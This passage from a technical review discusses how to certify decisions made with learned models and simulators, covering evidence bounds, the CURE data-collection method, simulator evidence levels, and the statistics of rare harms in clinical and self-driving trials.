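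The hard part is finding a valid B. One option is to sample every state-action pair afresh. With 16 states, four actions, four steps and rewards between 0 and 1, certifying a gain of 1.2 out of a possible 4 would take about 250,000 observations by the paper's formula, even if the model were perfect. The tester must also be able to put the system into any chosen state. But one such audit covers any number of later comparisons. In an experiment with 200 comparisons, reusing an audit took 664 observations, while repeating it each time took 350,400.

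A less demanding option is to measure the model's error on past decisions whose true results are known, and assume that future decisions come from the same population. This limits how often the rule for accepting decisions lets through a harmful one, as a share of all decisions but not as a share of accepted ones. If the limit is 5% and the rule accepts one decision in ten, up to half of the accepted decisions could be harmful.

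Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the evidence any such rule needs. In their example, a reference action succeeds half the time. A new action succeeds with probability 1/2 + γ in one world and 1/2 − γ in another. Here γ is the size of the gain or loss and has nothing to do with discounting. Suppose a test must accept the new action with probability at least 1 − δ in the good world and at most δ in the bad one. The number of queries, meaning observations of what an action leads to, is then at least

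n ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ) / (16γ²)

where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For δ = 0.05, this is about 17 queries when γ is 0.1 and about 1,656 when γ is 0.01. The simple rule of accepting the action if it succeeds in more than half of its trials needs about 65 and 6,800, so the limit is fairly close to what a tester can achieve. An agent can therefore check a large improvement cheaply, but no method can reliably confirm a tiny one with a few trials.

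In simulated worlds, accepting every predicted gain led to harmful decisions in 5.1% of 11,520 cases, and the Dual-Frontier rule reduced this to 0.3%. With little evidence, the fully certified version sometimes accepted nothing. Zhu and colleagues also applied the idea to small language models that call software tools. For one of them, always following the learned model's suggestions lowered the average success rate from 63% to 51%, while following them selectively raised it to 92%. For the selective version, they calibrated the error bound on a fifth of the benchmark, where the correct answers were known, and they do not claim a finite-state certificate for this version.

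### Collecting data where a check fails

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, study robots that plan with video. Their learned model takes a picture of a scene and a proposed action, then generates a video of the result, which the planner scores. Their November 2026 method, CURE, compares the planner with each fixed action b:

Cert_b = predicted gain over b − ε̂ × ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖

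The support weights α̂_b and α̂_π are the importance weights for always taking b and for following the planner. The double bars denote a root-mean-square average over the log, so the penalty is large when the planner and the fixed action differ on actions the log rarely contains. ε̂ is the typical size of the model's error on held-out data, excluding any error shared by all actions. The model passes if Cert_b is above a small negative tolerance for every b.

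For the clinic's severe cases, a planner that always chooses drug B has a predicted gain of 0.2 over always giving drug A. Drug B's importance weight is 600, which makes the root-mean-square difference about 24.5. With the correct error of 0.15, the penalty is 3.7, so the model clearly fails. But the clinic has to estimate that error from about five held-out patients on drug B. If four of them happened to recover, the estimated error would be close to zero and the model could pass.

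Every input to the check except the tolerance is an estimate. The predicted gain comes from the learned model, the weights from a fitted estimate of the logging policy, and ε̂ from a regression on held-out errors. Kim and colleagues state that the certification holds with high probability, but their formula includes no margin for errors in the weights or in ε̂. They also assume that no hidden cause influenced the logged actions. The planner's score is therefore an estimated bound. To be a certificate in the sense used here, it would need a valid confidence limit for the whole penalty, which is hardest to get for rare actions.

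However, the score worked well as a warning. In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks on a table, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. On this scale, 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average random one. The 22% selected by a standard measure of video quality had a regret of 0.49, which was higher than that of the decisions it rejected.

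When the model fails because data are missing, CURE collects new data on the rare actions. It sets a largest acceptable weight and counts how many more records each action needs to get below it. If the clinic set that limit at 20 and used CURE's formula for two equally weighted drugs, it would need at least 2.5% of severe patients on drug B, which means treating about 140 more of them with it. Their results would probably lower the model's estimate from 0.8 to about 0.5, but the margin of 11 points would still be too wide to certify that drug A is better.

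In the block-pushing task, logs with very few unusual actions led to a regret of 0.73. CURE reduced it to 0.29 by adding 300 recordings where data were missing. Adding the same number from the original logging policy, or where the model was most uncertain, reduced it only to 0.38. Spreading the recordings evenly over all actions did almost as well as CURE, at 0.31, because nearly every action lacked data. Giving rare recordings more weight in training did not help with these sparse logs, but it reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17 when unusual actions made up 5% of the log.

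### What a simulator must show

A tester with a good simulator could run most trials there, but a learned simulator needs testing too. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, proposed five levels of evidence in July 2026, mainly with self-driving cars in mind. A simulator must meet each level before it can claim the next:

| Level | What the simulator must show | What a test in it is worth |
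|---|---|---|
| L0 | Realistic, stable video | Nothing |
| L1 | Different commands have correspondingly different results | It responds to the policy, perhaps wrongly |
| L2 | Correct reactions within declared conditions and a time limit, and refusal outside them | Results are valid within those limits |
| L3 | A way to tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Failures outside the limits are visible, but results there still don't count |
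| L4 | Measured agreement with real outcomes within the limits | Results count as evidence of safety |

Oefinger and colleagues measured parts of the lowest three levels for two video models of driving, Vista and Epona. Vista's videos were slightly more realistic by the usual measure, but Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre 54% of the time, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% by chance. Epona's average distance from the commanded path also stayed within 1.8 metres for 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's. Realism was therefore a poor guide to which model would be better for testing, much as prediction error was in Singh's audit of robot simulators.

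The proposal is sensible, but nobody has shown that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that general methods for setting and enforcing the limits at L2 do not exist yet, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce. L4 also needs real-world trials, so a simulator can reduce their number but can't replace them all. Agreement for one group of policies may not extend to a policy that behaves very differently.

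### Rare harms and changing environments

Trials are least helpful for rare disasters. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, a trial of 738 patients has a 48% chance of seeing no deaths from it. After n independent trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves that if a car has an accident with probability p per trial, 1/p trials are not enough to reliably distinguish it from a car that never has accidents.

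For fatal car crashes, the required test distance is hundreds of millions of miles. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles as the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates 844 million miles without a fatal failure for a target of half the human rate, including a safety factor of two.

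The trials can cause harm. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) points out that testing an unproven car on public roads without a driver in control is dangerous. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a robot's hardware will stop unsafe actions. In a clinic, doctors could overrule the policy when they expect harm, but the trial would then measure the policy together with the doctors' corrections.

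A trial certifies only what it tested. If 738 patients always got drug B, their recovery rate does not directly show how well patients would do on drug B followed by drug A. Changing the policy creates a similar problem. *Certified Control* notes that changing a car's software invalidates the statistical evidence from miles it has already driven. The usual calculations also assume independent trials and a constant failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions.

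The clinic's environment could change if the bacteria became resistant to drug B. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by adding an assumed maximum drift to their bound on the model's error. In the example with 16 states and four steps, a drift of up to 0.01 in the transition probabilities would add 0.12 to B. But results from before the change cannot show how large the drift will be. The clinic could keep assigning a few patients to each drug at random after the trial. It could then notice falling recovery rates, but only after some patients had received the less effective drug.
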